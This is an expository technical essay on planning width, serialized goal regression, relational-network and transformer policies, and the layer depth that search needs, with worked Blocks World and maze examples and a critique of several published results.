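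Opt(*s*, {pᵢ} ∪ *c*ᵢ ∪ *c*, ∅) ⊆ Opt(*s*, {p₁, …, pᵢ} ∪ *c*, ∅)

for every *i*. In words, any shortest plan that makes pᵢ and the protected atoms true must make the unprotected earlier preconditions true as well. On the tower, the shortest plans for having an empty hand and a clear B take four actions, and all of them leave B on A, so the rule passes. If it protected nothing, it would fail. The hand is empty at the start, so the shortest plan for handsfree alone has no actions at all, and B is still covered. That is why the width is 1 and not 0.

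The reason for the stricter condition is that rules may mention objects that do not appear in their goal, which Mao and colleagues call free variables. Take a rule for delivering a package:

at(package, place) ← in(package, truck), at(truck, place) ‖ unload(package, truck, place)

The goal doesn't specify the truck, so the search has to try several. To stay fast, it should solve each subgoal once, store the plan, and reuse it. But the shortest plan for at(truck, place) sends the truck straight there without the package. If the search can't rely on the stored plan, it has to solve the subgoal again from every state that earlier choices might lead to, and the number of these states can grow exponentially. The strict condition guarantees that one stored plan is enough for each combination of a goal and a protected set. For this rule, it requires the search to protect in(package, truck).

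The regression width of a problem is the smallest *k* for which serialized goal regression can solve it using rules that satisfy the strict condition and have width at most *k*. By Theorem 3.2, the search then takes time O(*N*^(*k*+1)), apart from polynomial factors for trying out actions and orders, because each call has *N* choices for the goal and about *N*^*k* for the protected atoms. With 50 blocks, there are *N* = 2,601 atoms, so width 1 gives about 6.8 million pairs of a goal and a protected atom, while plain backward search has 2^2601 possible goal sets. The program doesn't need to know the good rules in advance. It can try all rules of width *k*, and Mao and colleagues argue that the bad ones take extra time but do no other harm.

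### Forward width

Planning researchers had already used the word "width" for measures of how hard a problem is. *Act local, think global* (Chen and Gimenez, 2007) measures roughly how many variables have to change to bring a state closer to a goal. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) proposes a different measure, which comes with a simple search algorithm. Mao and colleagues mention both as sources of their idea, but the theorem linking regression width to forward search uses the later measure.

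The algorithm, IW(*k*), is a breadth-first search from the initial state that discards a new state unless some set of at most *k* atoms is true there for the first time in the search. On the four-block tower, IW(1) first lifts D, which makes holding(D) true for the first time. Putting D back on C makes no new atom true, so the search discards that state. Putting D on the table makes on-table(D) true, and the search continues through holding(C), on-table(C) and holding(B), which leaves A clear. Since each state it keeps must contain a new atom, IW(1) keeps at most 2,601 states beyond the initial one in a world of 50 blocks.

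The forward width of a problem is the smallest *k* for which some chain of atom sets, each with at most *k* atoms, meets three conditions. The first set must be true in the initial state. Every shortest plan for one set must become a shortest plan for the next when a single action is added, and every shortest plan for the last set must be a shortest plan for the goal. For clearing A, the chain clear(D), holding(D), on-table(D), holding(C), on-table(C), holding(B) meets these conditions with one atom in each set.

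Bonet and Geffner (2023) use a slightly more general definition in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* and show that the forward width is 1 for goals of the form clear(x) and 2 for on(x, y). In the three-block problem, for example, the chain has to include the pair holding(C), clear(A), because holding(C) alone is not enough if B is on A. Bonet and Geffner also confirm that IW(*k*) finds a shortest plan for every problem of forward width *k* or less after expanding at most *N*^*k* states.

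Small forward widths are common when the goal is a single atom. Lipovetzky and Geffner split the goals of standard benchmark problems into 37,921 problems with one goal atom each. IW(1) solved 37% of these problems and IW(2) another 51%, averaged over the domains. Running IW(1), IW(2) and so on in turn solved 34,627 of the problems within the limits on time and memory, while ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762.

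Mao and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that a problem of regression width *k* has a forward width of at most *k* + 1. Each action in the serialized plan achieves one atom while the search protects at most *k* others. These atoms can't all have been true together earlier, because the search could then have used a shorter plan, and the plan is already as short as possible. So each action makes a set of at most *k* + 1 atoms true together for the first time, and IW(*k* + 1) keeps the resulting state.

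The forward width can also be smaller than this bound. Clearing A has regression width 1, so the theorem allows a forward width of 2, but the actual forward width is 1. The backward search has to empty the hand and make sure C does not go back on B. The forward chain uses on-table(C) instead, and C can't be on the table and on B at once.

Mao and colleagues see an advantage in regression width because one can work it out by going through a domain's actions and asking how their preconditions can follow one another. Proofs about forward width usually require analyzing the solutions. Song and colleagues proved that forward width has no quick general test. Deciding whether it is at most *k* is coNP-complete for any fixed *k*, and PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, when *k* is part of the input. Regression width isn't easy to establish mechanically either. Mao and colleagues acknowledge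 that whether a rule satisfies the strict condition depends on the state and can be hard to compute.

### A network whose breadth does not grow

By Theorem 4.2, if a problem has regression width *k*, its shortest plan has *T* actions, and no atom involves more than β objects, then a relational network of depth O(*T*) and breadth (*k* + 1)·β can act as a policy for it. In Blocks World, β is 2, and for clearing a block *k* is 1, so the breadth is 4 at any tower height. The plain construction's stated breadth is 10 for a tower of four blocks and 42 for a tower of twenty.

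With 50 blocks, there are 50⁴ = 6.25 million groups of four, counting those that repeat a block, and each layer stores a vector for every group. This is a lot of memory for a problem that a short rule can solve, but it grows only as the fourth power of the number of blocks. A small regression width reduces only the network's breadth. The number of layers must still grow in proportion to the length of the plan, so taller towers need deeper networks.

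The published proof uses Theorem 3.3 to replace the serialized backward search with IW(*k* + 1), and builds a network that searches forward from the present state. The formula (*k* + 1)·β suggests that a network could also run the backward search itself. One goal atom and *k* protected atoms mention at most (*k* + 1)·β objects, so the network could store something about every such combination of objects and search backward over them.

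For every set *t* of up to *k* + 1 atoms, this network stores whether the search has reached *t* and whether each atom is true in *s*ₜ, the state at the end of the plan found for *t*. In each round, it tries every action possible in the stored state of each set it has reached. If an action leads to a state that contains a new set *t*′, the network marks *t*′ as reached and stores that state as *s*ₜ′. After *T* rounds it has reached the goal, and the policy takes the first action of the plan. When the network runs again in the next state, the rest of the chain is still valid, so the policy continues along a shortest plan.

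Mao and colleagues write only that the same trick would work for the backward version if the network kept the best plan for each pair of a goal and a protected set. They leave out the construction because it is more complicated. The proof shows that a small policy exists by building one that contains no regressed goals, even though the theorem's title refers to compiling serialized goal regression. A trained network of the predicted size could therefore be searching forward, backward, or not at all.

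In the forward construction, the network has to relate the objects in *t* to the objects in an atom to record whether that atom is true in *s*ₜ. Because these objects may all be different, this seems to require a breadth of at least (*k* + 2)·β, which is 6 for *k* = 1. With 50 blocks, that would mean 15.6 billion groups instead of 6.25 million. The breadth would still not depend on the height of the tower.

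The proof also doesn't cover the case where two different actions reach the same set in the same round. An ordinary program keeps whichever state it generates first, but a relational network treats interchangeable blocks alike, so it has no basis on which to pick one state over the other. Giving the network an arbitrary numbering of the blocks as an extra input could break such ties, though it might require somewhat more breadth.

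Forward and backward search perform differently in practice, even when both use novelty to discard states. In *Width-Based Backward Search*, Lei and Lipovetzky (2021) tested forward and backward versions of a planner that combines novelty with estimates of the distance to the goal. On 1,095 benchmark problems, most of which have several goals, the forward version solved 765 and the backward version 391. The backward version did better in a few domains, especially Floortile, where it solved all 20 problems and the forward version solved 2.

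A network can also benefit from a search that runs outside it. Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, use an ordinary program to run IW(1) from the current state. A graph network then scores all the states the program reaches, and the policy jumps to the best one, which may be many actions away. The network only has to select the next state from this set, which often requires less expressive power than choosing single actions.

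Even IW(1) becomes slow on very large problems because it has so many atoms to check. In Blocks World, the number of atoms grows with the square of the number of blocks. The largest Blocks World problem in the benchmark that Aichmüller and colleagues used has 488 blocks and about 239,000 atoms. They therefore introduced a coarser novelty test that replaces all but one of the objects in an atom with their types. The number of atoms to check then grows only linearly with the number of objects, but the search is no longer guaranteed to find a plan. They report that the resulting policies outperformed both earlier learned policies and LAMA, a strong classical planner, on this benchmark.

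### Six familiar domains

Mao and colleagues apply their analysis to six standard domains, each with a single atom as the goal.

| Domain | Regression width | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 1 | constant | grows |
| Logistics | 0 | constant | grows |
| Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) | 0 | constant | constant |
| Rover | 0 | constant | grows |
| Elevator (a lift carries passengers) | 0 | constant | grows |
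| Sokoban (a worker pushes boxes through a maze) | not serializable | grows | grows |

"Grows" means that the figure depends on the number of objects. Gripper has constant depth because the robot can move directly between any two rooms, so the network doesn't have to find a path.

The table is less well supported than the theorems. Mao and colleagues write out the rules only for Blocks World and Logistics, and state that the other domains are similar. The table's zeros also conflict with Theorem 3.3. Under that theorem, a problem of regression width 0 has a forward width of at most 1, so IW(1) should solve it. But in Lipovetzky and Geffner's experiments, IW(1) solved none of the single-goal problems in Gripper or Elevators, and it failed on 82% of those in Logistics and 53% of those in Rovers. The benchmark versions of these domains may differ from the simplified ones Mao and colleagues had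 in mind, but Gripper is simple enough to check by hand.

To deliver a ball, the robot must hold the ball, be in the right room, and then drop the ball. The shortest plan for being in the right room is to go there without the ball. A rule that protects nothing therefore violates the strict condition, and the search has to protect "the robot holds the ball" while the robot moves, which makes the regression width 1. IW(1) fails for the same reason. It has already reached a state with the robot in the other room, so it discards the later state in which the robot arrives there with the ball. With *k* = 1 the theorem gives a breadth of 4 instead of 2, which is still constant.

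The entry for Blocks World is right for goals like clear(A), but it is doubtful for on(x, y). If x has a block on it and y is clear, the hand has to put that block down without covering x or y, which takes two protected atoms. In the three-block problem with the goal on(C, A), neither order of the preconditions is safe, so the problem doesn't seem to have a regression width. The claim that a network of constant breadth exists still holds, because the proof depends only on the forward width, which Lipovetzky and Geffner state is at most 2 for every single-atom goal in Blocks World.

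For Sokoban, Mao and colleagues argue that no simple rule determines the order in which to move several boxes out of the way. This explains why their construction doesn't apply, but it doesn't rule out another kind of small network. Lipovetzky and Geffner found that 27% of single-goal Sokoban problems needed more than IW(2), so the forward width is often larger there. But their experiment covered problems of limited size, so it can't show that the width grows without bound.

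The constant breadths in the table are likewise only upper bounds. A network of breadth 4 is enough for clearing a block, but the theorem doesn't show whether a narrower one would also work. Ståhlberg and colleagues' network has breadth 2, and its results on clearing a block suggest that a narrower one would.

The restriction to single-atom goals matters because the "finish" action that combines several goals into one has all of them as preconditions. The search has to serialize these preconditions, whose number isn't fixed, and Mao and colleagues note that this usually fails in these domains if the plan has to be as short as possible. The evidence against a fixed width is stronger for Blocks World, where finding shortest plans for arbitrary goals is NP-hard. Bonet and Geffner conclude that its forward width is unbounded unless P = NP, and by Theorem 3.3 the same holds for its regression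 width.

Mao and colleagues mention that two such goals can be made serializable by introducing a new atom that stands for both. Every action that affects either goal then needs several versions, depending on whether the other goal holds, and the number of versions grows exponentially with the number of goals combined.

Accepting longer plans is often easier. In Logistics, Gripper, Rover and Elevator, a policy can achieve the goals one at a time, so each is a single-atom problem. Lipovetzky and Geffner tested a planner that works this way, running IW until it has achieved one more goal and then restarting from the state it has reached. It solved all 50 Blocks World problems, all 50 Gripper problems and all 28 Logistics problems, and no step needed more than IW(3).

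## Policies that find the same action without searching

The compiled searches keep many alternatives in their layers because the action descriptions alone don't determine which action should come last. Someone who has played with blocks knows that to clear one, you take off the block directly on top of it, after clearing that block in the same way. Mao and colleagues show that if a small network can supply this kind of knowledge, a policy can follow a single chain of subgoals to its next action. With the right extra input, the policy can choose that action without following the chain.

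### Rule selectors

Serialized goal regression has three choices to make for each goal: which action comes last, in what order to achieve its preconditions, and which objects to put in place of the free variables. A rule selector makes all three at once. It is a function select(*s*, g, *c*) of the current state, a goal atom and the set of protected atoms, and it returns one action with one ordered list of preconditions. It consists of rules of the form

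g ← p₁, p₂, …, pₙ ‖ *a*, if ρ(*s*, *c*)

where ρ is a first-order formula about the current state and the protected atoms. Three rules are enough for clearing a block.

| Goal | Condition | Preconditions, in order | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear(x) | y is on x | on(y, x), clear(y), handsfree | unstack(y, x) |
| clear(x) | the hand holds x | holding(x) | place-table(x) |
| handsfree | the hand holds x | holding(x) | place-table(x) |

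At most one block can be directly on x, so the condition in the first row also determines y. The goal of delivering a package does not specify which truck to use, but often any truck works. Mao and colleagues warn that a simple selector may not exist when such choices must be made carefully, for instance because space or carrying capacity is limited.

By Theorem 4.3, if a relational network of depth *D*ᵣ and breadth *B*ᵣ computes the selector, and the selector's rules lead to a plan, then a relational network of depth O(*d*·*D*ᵣ) and breadth max(*B*ᵣ, β) can act as a policy for the problem. Here *d* is the depth of the regression tree, which is the length of the longest chain of subgoals in which each is a precondition for achieving the one before. As before, β is the largest number of objects in an atom.

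The network in the proof holds one goal atom at a time, together with its protected atoms. In each round, it applies the selector to the goal and checks the rule's preconditions in the current state. If all are true, it outputs the rule's action. Otherwise, the first false precondition becomes the next goal, and the preconditions before it join the protected atoms.

On the four-block tower, the goal changes from clear(A) to clear(B) to clear(C), as in the serialized search. The preconditions for clear(C) are all true, so the network outputs unstack(D, C) after three rounds, while plain backward search needs five regressions to reach the same action.

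Once the hand has lifted D, the chain is clear(A), clear(B), handsfree. The third rule then gives place-table(D). Putting D back on C would also empty the hand, but the selector has no rule with that action, so the network never has to exclude it.

The set of protected atoms grows with the tower, but the breadth in the theorem doesn't, because each layer holds only one such set. The network can store that set by marking each atom as protected or not, and the mark for on(B, A) is a feature of the pair (B, A). Plain backward search holds many sets at once, so it also has to record which atoms belong together, which requires features of large groups. The three rules above relate two blocks at a time, so breadth 2 is enough for clearing a block, whereas Theorem 4.2 gives 4.

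How much smaller the theorem makes the network depends on how hard ρ is to compute. Defining ρ as "this rule belongs to a shortest plan" and computing it by search would give a valid selector, but the network would be no smaller. Mao and colleagues have no automatic method for finding a selector that is easy to compute, and expect people or machine learning to supply one. The theorem doesn't guarantee shortest plans either, since the policy is only as good as the rules its selector picks. For clearing a block, the three rules do give a shortest plan.

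### How long the chain gets

Mao and colleagues estimate the depth of the regression tree as O(log_*b* *T*), where *b* is the average number of preconditions per rule that need work of their own. For example, suppose a robot builds a machine by joining two parts, builds each of those by joining two smaller parts, and so on for ten levels. The plan has 1,023 joining actions, but no part is more than ten levels down, so the policy passes through at most ten subgoals to find the next action. The compiled searches would need about 1,023 rounds.

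This estimate assumes that the work divides fairly evenly among the preconditions, which it doesn't on the tower. The rule for clear(x) usually has two preconditions that need work, but handsfree takes one action and clear(y) takes all the rest. With 20 blocks in the tower, the plan has 37 actions. The base-2 logarithm of 37 is about 5, but the chain has 19 subgoals. For such cases, Mao and colleagues suggest either applying the same layer as many times as the problem requires or looking for a shortcut.

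### Two shortcuts

The first shortcut is to add a relation above(x, y) to the input, which is true when x is anywhere above y in the same tower. The top block is then the only one that satisfies above(x, A) ∧ clear(x), which in the four-block tower is D. The complete policy puts the held block on the table if there is one, and otherwise unstacks the clear block above A. A fixed number of layers can compute this for a tower of any height. *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (2021) describes the same policy as a loop that picks up the topmost block above a given block and puts it on the table, until no blocks remain above the given one.

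The second shortcut is for finding a path through a maze without loops. Mao and colleagues start at the goal and explore the maze depth-first, always taking the rightmost turn. This gives a sequence of corridors, which includes the agent's starting corridor if any path connects it to the goal. Regression then runs along a single chain of corridors. They say a simple shortcut gives the next move, but don't describe it.

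A policy can return to the goal by leaving each place through the corridor by which the exploration first reached it. Suppose a corridor leads from the goal G to a junction J, with a dead end E on the right and the start S on the left. The exploration visits G, J, E, J and S in that order. It first reaches J from G and S from J, so the policy moves from S to J to G. Reversing the whole exploration would also lead to G, but with a detour into E.

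### Where the saved work went

Both shortcuts move work into preparing the input. *Marvin* (2011), which describes a planner, gives the usual recursive definition of `above`: x is above y if x is on y, or if x is on some z that is above y. Computing this from the `on` atoms one link at a time takes as many rounds as there are links, so whoever supplies `above` has already followed the tower to its top. The maze ordering likewise requires exploring the whole maze from the goal, so each new goal needs a new ordering.

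If a relation like *above* is removed from the problem description, its facts still have to be derived. One method in *Marvin* replaces the relation's definition with extra actions that derive the facts when the plan needs them, which makes the plan longer. *In Defense of PDDL Axioms* (Thiébaux et al.) proves that no translation can eliminate such definitions in general if plans and domain descriptions may grow only polynomially.

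Supplying the right relations can also be most of the difficulty in learning a policy. *Learning Generalized Policies from Planning Examples Using Concept Languages* (Martín and Geffner, 2004) discusses earlier experiments by Roni Khardon, who learned Blocks World rules from 4,800 solved problems with eight blocks. The rules solved 79% of new eight-block problems and 48% of problems with 20 blocks, while the planner that had produced the training solutions solved none of the 20-block problems. But Khardon had given the learner the relation "above" and another for blocks already in their final place. Martín and Geffner object that such relations may be as hard to provide as the knowledge the learner is supposed to find.

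A program can instead search once, before the policy has any problems to solve. *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans* (2018) uses two features to describe the Blocks World task of clearing a block x: whether the hand holds a block, and how many blocks are above x. The two abstract actions are picking up a block, which lowers the count, and emptying the hand, which leaves the count unchanged. A planner solves this small problem, and the resulting policy clears x for any number and arrangement of blocks. The planner searches over a description in which x is the only individual block.

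*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes Moose, a program that does the backward search in advance. On small training problems, Moose finds a shortest plan for one goal atom at a time. It then regresses the goal through the plan, and after each step replaces the particular objects with variables to produce a rule. On a new problem, it looks for a rule whose conditions hold and carries out that rule's actions. In tests on twelve domains, Moose solved every problem, except that two of its five training runs missed one Logistics problem.

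For the four-block tower, this method gives five rules, one for each regression. The last rule applies when three blocks are stacked above x, the top block is clear and the hand is empty, and it prescribes the entire five-action plan. None of the five rules matches a tower with a fifth block. Chen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only where the plan for each goal has bounded length, and they leave domains that need relations such as "above" to future work.

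Neural networks store the result of such work in their weights. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) presents a method that combines search with learning and can produce nearly perfect general policies that run without searching. In domains such as Sokoban, where a compact policy of that quality is hard or impossible to learn, the method instead learns estimates that speed up a search.

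### Four networks, one action

The next table compares four ways to compute the first action on the tower. Here, *m* is the number of blocks above A, and a round is the fixed group of layers that carries out one step of the method.

| Network | What its middle layers hold | Example of an action it rejects | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backward search | Many sets of required atoms, such as on(B, A), clear(B), holding(C) | place-table(A) | 2*m* − 1 |
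| Forward search | The sets of one or two atoms reached so far, each with a state: first holding(D), then on-table(D), then holding(C) | stack(D, C) | 2*m* − 1 |
| Single chain | One subgoal and its protected atoms: clear(A), then clear(B), then clear(C) | none | *m* |
| Lookup with above | Which blocks are above A and clear | none | 1 |

All four output unstack(D, C). The two searches also work through useless actions such as those in the table. The chain includes unstack(B, A) and unstack(C, B) only as later steps of the plan, not as alternatives. The lookup checks every block and skips C because C isn't clear, but it never computes the result of lifting C.

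If all four networks have the same number of rounds, taller towers can distinguish some of them. With ten rounds, the two searches can handle up to five blocks above A, the chain ten, and the lookup any number. (The backward network also needs more breadth.) But someone who sees only the actions doesn't know how many rounds a network uses, so they can't tell a chain with 10 rounds from a forward search with 19 this way, because both succeed with ten blocks above A and fail with eleven.

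Ties between equally good actions can also distinguish these policies. Suppose the hand holds D and there is a second tower with G on top. Putting D on G is as good as putting it on the table, so either search could choose it, while the chain and the lookup always use the table. But a search that breaks ties in favour of the table would again be indistinguishable from them.

Testing with a new kind of goal reveals more about how a policy works. If the goal is holding(A), the backward network only has to start from a different set and the forward network only has to stop at a different atom, but the selector needs more rules and the lookup needs a new formula. Tests can't show this difference if the goal in every problem is to clear a block.

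One can also give the networks states that could never occur. Suppose all four receive the `above` relation as input, though the first three ignore it, and we delete `on(C, B)` but keep `above(D, A)`. The two searches find no plan, and the chain stops at `clear(B)` because no rule applies, but the lookup still gives `unstack(D, C)`.

Changing a network's internal activations distinguishes the chain from the lookup without requiring an impossible input. Suppose the second tower has E at the bottom, F on E and G on F. Replacing the subgoal clear(B) with clear(F) makes the chain output unstack(G, F), while the lookup has no subgoal to replace. This kind of test requires a hypothesis about what the middle layers represent and where.

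When the goal is to clear a block, the four networks behave identically on possible states if they have enough layers and breadth and break ties the same way. A policy that succeeds on towers much taller than those in its training has probably not memorised individual towers. Its success still doesn't show whether it searches, because the chain and the lookup also handle taller towers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that several explanations of a neural network can fit its inputs and outputs equally well.

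Trained networks that behave the same can differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones so far in a sequence of zeros and ones was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activity of chosen units with activity from a different input to find the smallest set of units that carried the answer. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. All 30 networks may still follow the same procedure with different numbers of units, which would be a smaller difference than that between a search and a lookup.

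He and colleagues also constructed a recurrent network and a feed-forward one whose outputs match exactly after a fixed delay. They prove that no number of trials can tell the two apart if each trial only sets the input and reads the output at that delay. When a single interior unit was recorded, the odds favored the right network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

That comparison was easy because both candidates were known in advance, down to the behaviour of each unit. With a trained network, even internal evidence can fit more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an experiment on a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to tell whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms against the network's internal activity and found perfect implementations of both, each in several places.

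## How many layers or steps a search needs

The compiled backward and forward searches both need about one round of layers for every action in the plan. Some problems need fewer rounds. In path-finding, a network with enough storage finds a path of 50 moves in 6 rounds. A network with too few layers can spread a search over many runs and keep the intermediate results in text or a vector, which changes where an observer would have to look for the search.

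### Two ways to find a path

Suppose a robot has to reach a place g, and edge(x, y) is true when it can move from x to y in one action. Regressing "the robot is at y" through this move gives "the robot is at x". Backward search therefore marks places outwards from g:

near^0(x) = ( x is g )

near^(*d*+1)(x) = near^*d*(x) ∨ ∃y ( edge(x, y) ∧ near^*d*(y) )

After *d* rounds, the marked places are those at most *d* moves from g. The formula has two variables and one quantifier, so an ordinary graph network can compute it with one layer per round. The robot moves to the neighbour that was marked first.

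The alternative is to ask about all pairs of places at once and join paths in the middle, so that x reaches y through some z:

link^0(x, y) = edge(x, y) ∨ ( x is y )

link^(*r*+1)(x, y) = ∃z ( link^*r*(x, z) ∧ link^*r*(z, y) )

Any path of up to 2^(*r*+1) moves has a midpoint that splits it into two paths of up to 2^*r* moves, so each round doubles the length the network can handle. A path of *T* moves takes about log₂ *T* rounds. The formula needs three variables, two for the ends of the path and one for the midpoint, just as "x is two blocks above y" needs a third variable for the block between x and y.

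The robot can't tell from these truth values alone which neighbour is closer to g, because after six rounds every place on a 50-move path counts as linked to g. The network can instead store the length of the shortest known path between each pair of places, and in each round take the smallest total length through any intermediate place z. The robot then moves to the neighbour nearest to g.

The table compares the two methods on 51 places in a row, with the robot at one end and g at the other.

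| | One step per round | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 2 | 3 |
| Rounds | 50 | 6 |
| Stored values | 51 (*n*) | 2,601 (*n*²) |
| Combinations to go through in each round | 2,601 pairs | 132,651 triples |

Doubling needs this much storage only because paths can branch. If each place leads to only one other, the network can just store where the robot arrives from each place after 2^*r* moves. In the next round it looks up the entry for that arrival point, which doubles the number of moves. This takes 51 values and still 6 rounds, but the network must be able to fetch information from a place many moves away. A graph network whose messages travel only along edges can't do this, but a transformer can, because each layer compares every input with every other.

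### Why this doesn't work for planning in general

On a map, the places are part of the input, and there are few enough of them to store something about every pair. In a general planning problem, each place is a whole state. Four blocks have 125 possible arrangements and so 15,625 pairs, which is manageable. Ten blocks have about 105 million arrangements and about 11 quadrillion pairs. Clearing the bottom block of a ten-block tower takes 17 actions, so doubling would reduce 17 rounds to 5 but would require storing something about all these pairs.

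Backward search avoids listing states because one goal set describes many of them. If these sets stayed small, a network could find plans between pairs of them and repeatedly join those plans to double their length, but on the tower the sets grow with every block. The forward search behind Mao and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 keeps its sets small. However, whether a plan can continue from one set to the next depends on the rest of the state, which is available only once the search reaches the first set, so the search can't work out the second half of a plan before the first.

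Even a complete list of states is not always enough for a shallow circuit to find a plan. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on planning when the outcomes of actions depend on chance. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of logarithmic depth can solve this problem, although an ordinary program can solve it in polynomial time. A plan for this problem must cover several outcomes of each action, so it has no single midpoint where it can be split.

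### Depth limits for transformers

Theorists who study transformers usually ask only whether the graph contains a path from s to t. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) explains why no fixed number of layers is likely to be enough for every graph size. Transformers of fixed depth can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can count.

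Nobody has proved that path-finding lies outside TC⁰. The belief that it does rests on a conjecture, stated in *Let Me Think!* (2025), that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of L, the class of problems solvable with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input size. Finding paths in undirected graphs is among the hardest problems in L, so a fixed-depth transformer that solved it for graphs of every size would refute the conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if the length of its vectors, or the number of blank tokens added to its input as working space, grows polynomially with the input size.

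The number of layers needs to grow only slowly with the size of the graph. Merrill and Sabharwal compile the doubling recursion into a transformer that uses *n*² input tokens for the pairs and *n*³ blank tokens for the triples. Each round takes two layers, and reading the input and the answer takes 18 more. For the 51 places this gives 30 layers, modestly fewer than the 50 of the step-by-step method, and about 135,000 tokens. For 1,001 places it gives 38 layers, but about a billion tokens. By their formula, 80 layers are enough for graphs with 2.1 billion vertices, a size they call practically unbounded. Such a graph would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens, so storage limits the size of the graph long before depth does.

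Much less storage is enough for undirected graphs. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) compare a transformer to a network of computers that each have little memory and exchange messages in rounds. They show that a transformer needs about one layer to imitate each round. An existing algorithm for such networks can therefore be converted into a transformer that finds the connected parts of a graph in O(log *D*) layers, where *D* is the largest distance, in moves, between any two connected vertices. The transformer's vectors can be far shorter than the list of vertices.

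They also prove that a transformer with such short vectors can't do it in fewer than about log *D* layers, if the "one-versus-two-cycle" conjecture is true. According to this conjecture, the computers need a logarithmic number of rounds to tell a single ring of *N* nodes from two rings of *N*/2. Every node has two neighbours in either case, so telling them apart requires information to travel a long way round. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends the lower bound, under the same conjecture, to transformers that also have a polynomial number of blank tokens.

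The doubling appears in trained networks. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers to follow a chain of *k* links through a string of letters, where each position leads to only one other. Networks with four layers did well up to *k* = 4, those with five up to *k* = 8, and those with six up to *k* = 16. These depths match their construction, and the networks' attention patterns also resembled it. The task has no branches, so the result doesn't show that training finds the recursion over all pairs, which takes more computation. For the all-pairs task, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can handle distances of up to 3^*L*.

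### A depth-first search in two layers

A transformer can write one move at a time and read what it has written before choosing the next, so it doesn't have to find the whole path in one forward pass (one run from input to output). This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) uses it for depth-first search, which goes on to an unvisited vertex whenever it can and otherwise returns to the one it came from.

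The prompt first lists the edges of a directed graph, with separate tokens for each edge's source and target, and then gives the vertex to find and the vertex to start from. The network then writes the vertices in the order it visits them.

Their construction has two layers. The first layer copies each token's predecessor into it, so that the token for an edge's target also records the source, and each vertex in the trace also records where the search came from. The second layer has two attention heads, which score the possible moves:

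- The forward head gives a score of *c*₁ to every vertex that the current one leads to and cancels it for vertices already in the trace.
- The backtracking head gives a lower score, *c*₂, to the vertex from which the search first entered the current one.

In a small maze, G leads to a junction J, which leads to S and to a dead end E. The search starts at G, and its target is S. After the network has written G, J, E, the forward head has no onward move to score from E, and the backtracking head gives *c*₂ to J, so the network writes J. At J, the forward head gives *c*₁ to both E and S but cancels the score for E. The backtracking head detects arrivals from G and E and a departure to E. The two moves involving E cancel, leaving *c*₂ for G. Since *c*₁ is larger than *c*₂, the network writes S.

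Ma and Sojoudi prove that one layer can't do this efficiently. They measure a layer by its "representation size", which is the number of heads times the vector length times the bits of precision. This is how much information the layer can deliver to one position. For *N* vertices, the two-layer network needs a size of O(*N* log *N*), while any one-layer network that works on all graphs needs a size at least on the order of *N*².

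The proof of the lower bound treats the network's computation as a message between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice encodes a string of bits in the targets of the edges, one bit per edge. Bob then chooses one edge and makes it start at the current vertex, so that the correct next move reveals that edge's bit. In a single layer, the information the current vertex gathers from the target tokens can't depend on Bob's choice, because those tokens contain nothing about their sources. That information must therefore be enough to recover all of Alice's bits, and a dense graph can encode about *N*² of them.

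Ma and Sojoudi stress that this comparison of one and two layers doesn't concern the number of weights or the running time. The weight matrices have about *N*² entries with either one layer or two, and on a dense graph the prompt alone has about *N*² tokens. The proof also depends on the prompt format. If each edge were a single token that included both its endpoints, as in the pair features of a relational network, the argument about the targets would no longer apply.

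### Looking ahead before each move

More layers let the network check whether a move leads to the target before writing it. Ma and Sojoudi show that for every *k* ≥ 3, a *k*-layer transformer can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) moves ahead, which is 9 moves with six layers. The first layer puts the two ends of each edge together, and the second collects what lies one move beyond each end. The next three layers double that distance to 2, 4 and 8. The last layer chooses a child from which the target is at most 8 moves away, and the move to that child brings the total to 9. To look ahead to the end of a 50-move path from its start, the network needs nine layers, which give a look-ahead of 65.

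The check only shows whether the target is within range. If two children qualify, the network takes the first in a fixed order, even if the other is closer. If none qualifies, it continues with ordinary depth-first search and may explore a large useless branch. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee short paths or exponentially fewer moves in the worst case.

The network also differs from an ordinary language model. Two-layer search uses attention without the usual softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. The look-ahead version lets tokens read later tokens as well as earlier ones, and keeps a list of reachable vertices at every edge token. The representation size is O(*N* log *N*) per position, but on a dense graph the lists together contain about *N*³ entries, as many as the doubling recursion has triples.

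Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training the two-layer network on one graph, under every possible relabelling of its vertices, shrinks the error towards zero on every graph with *N* vertices. The training graph is a short chain leading to a vertex with several dead ends. They fix the copying layer and train only the four matrices that determine what the second layer attends to, starting from specially chosen values.

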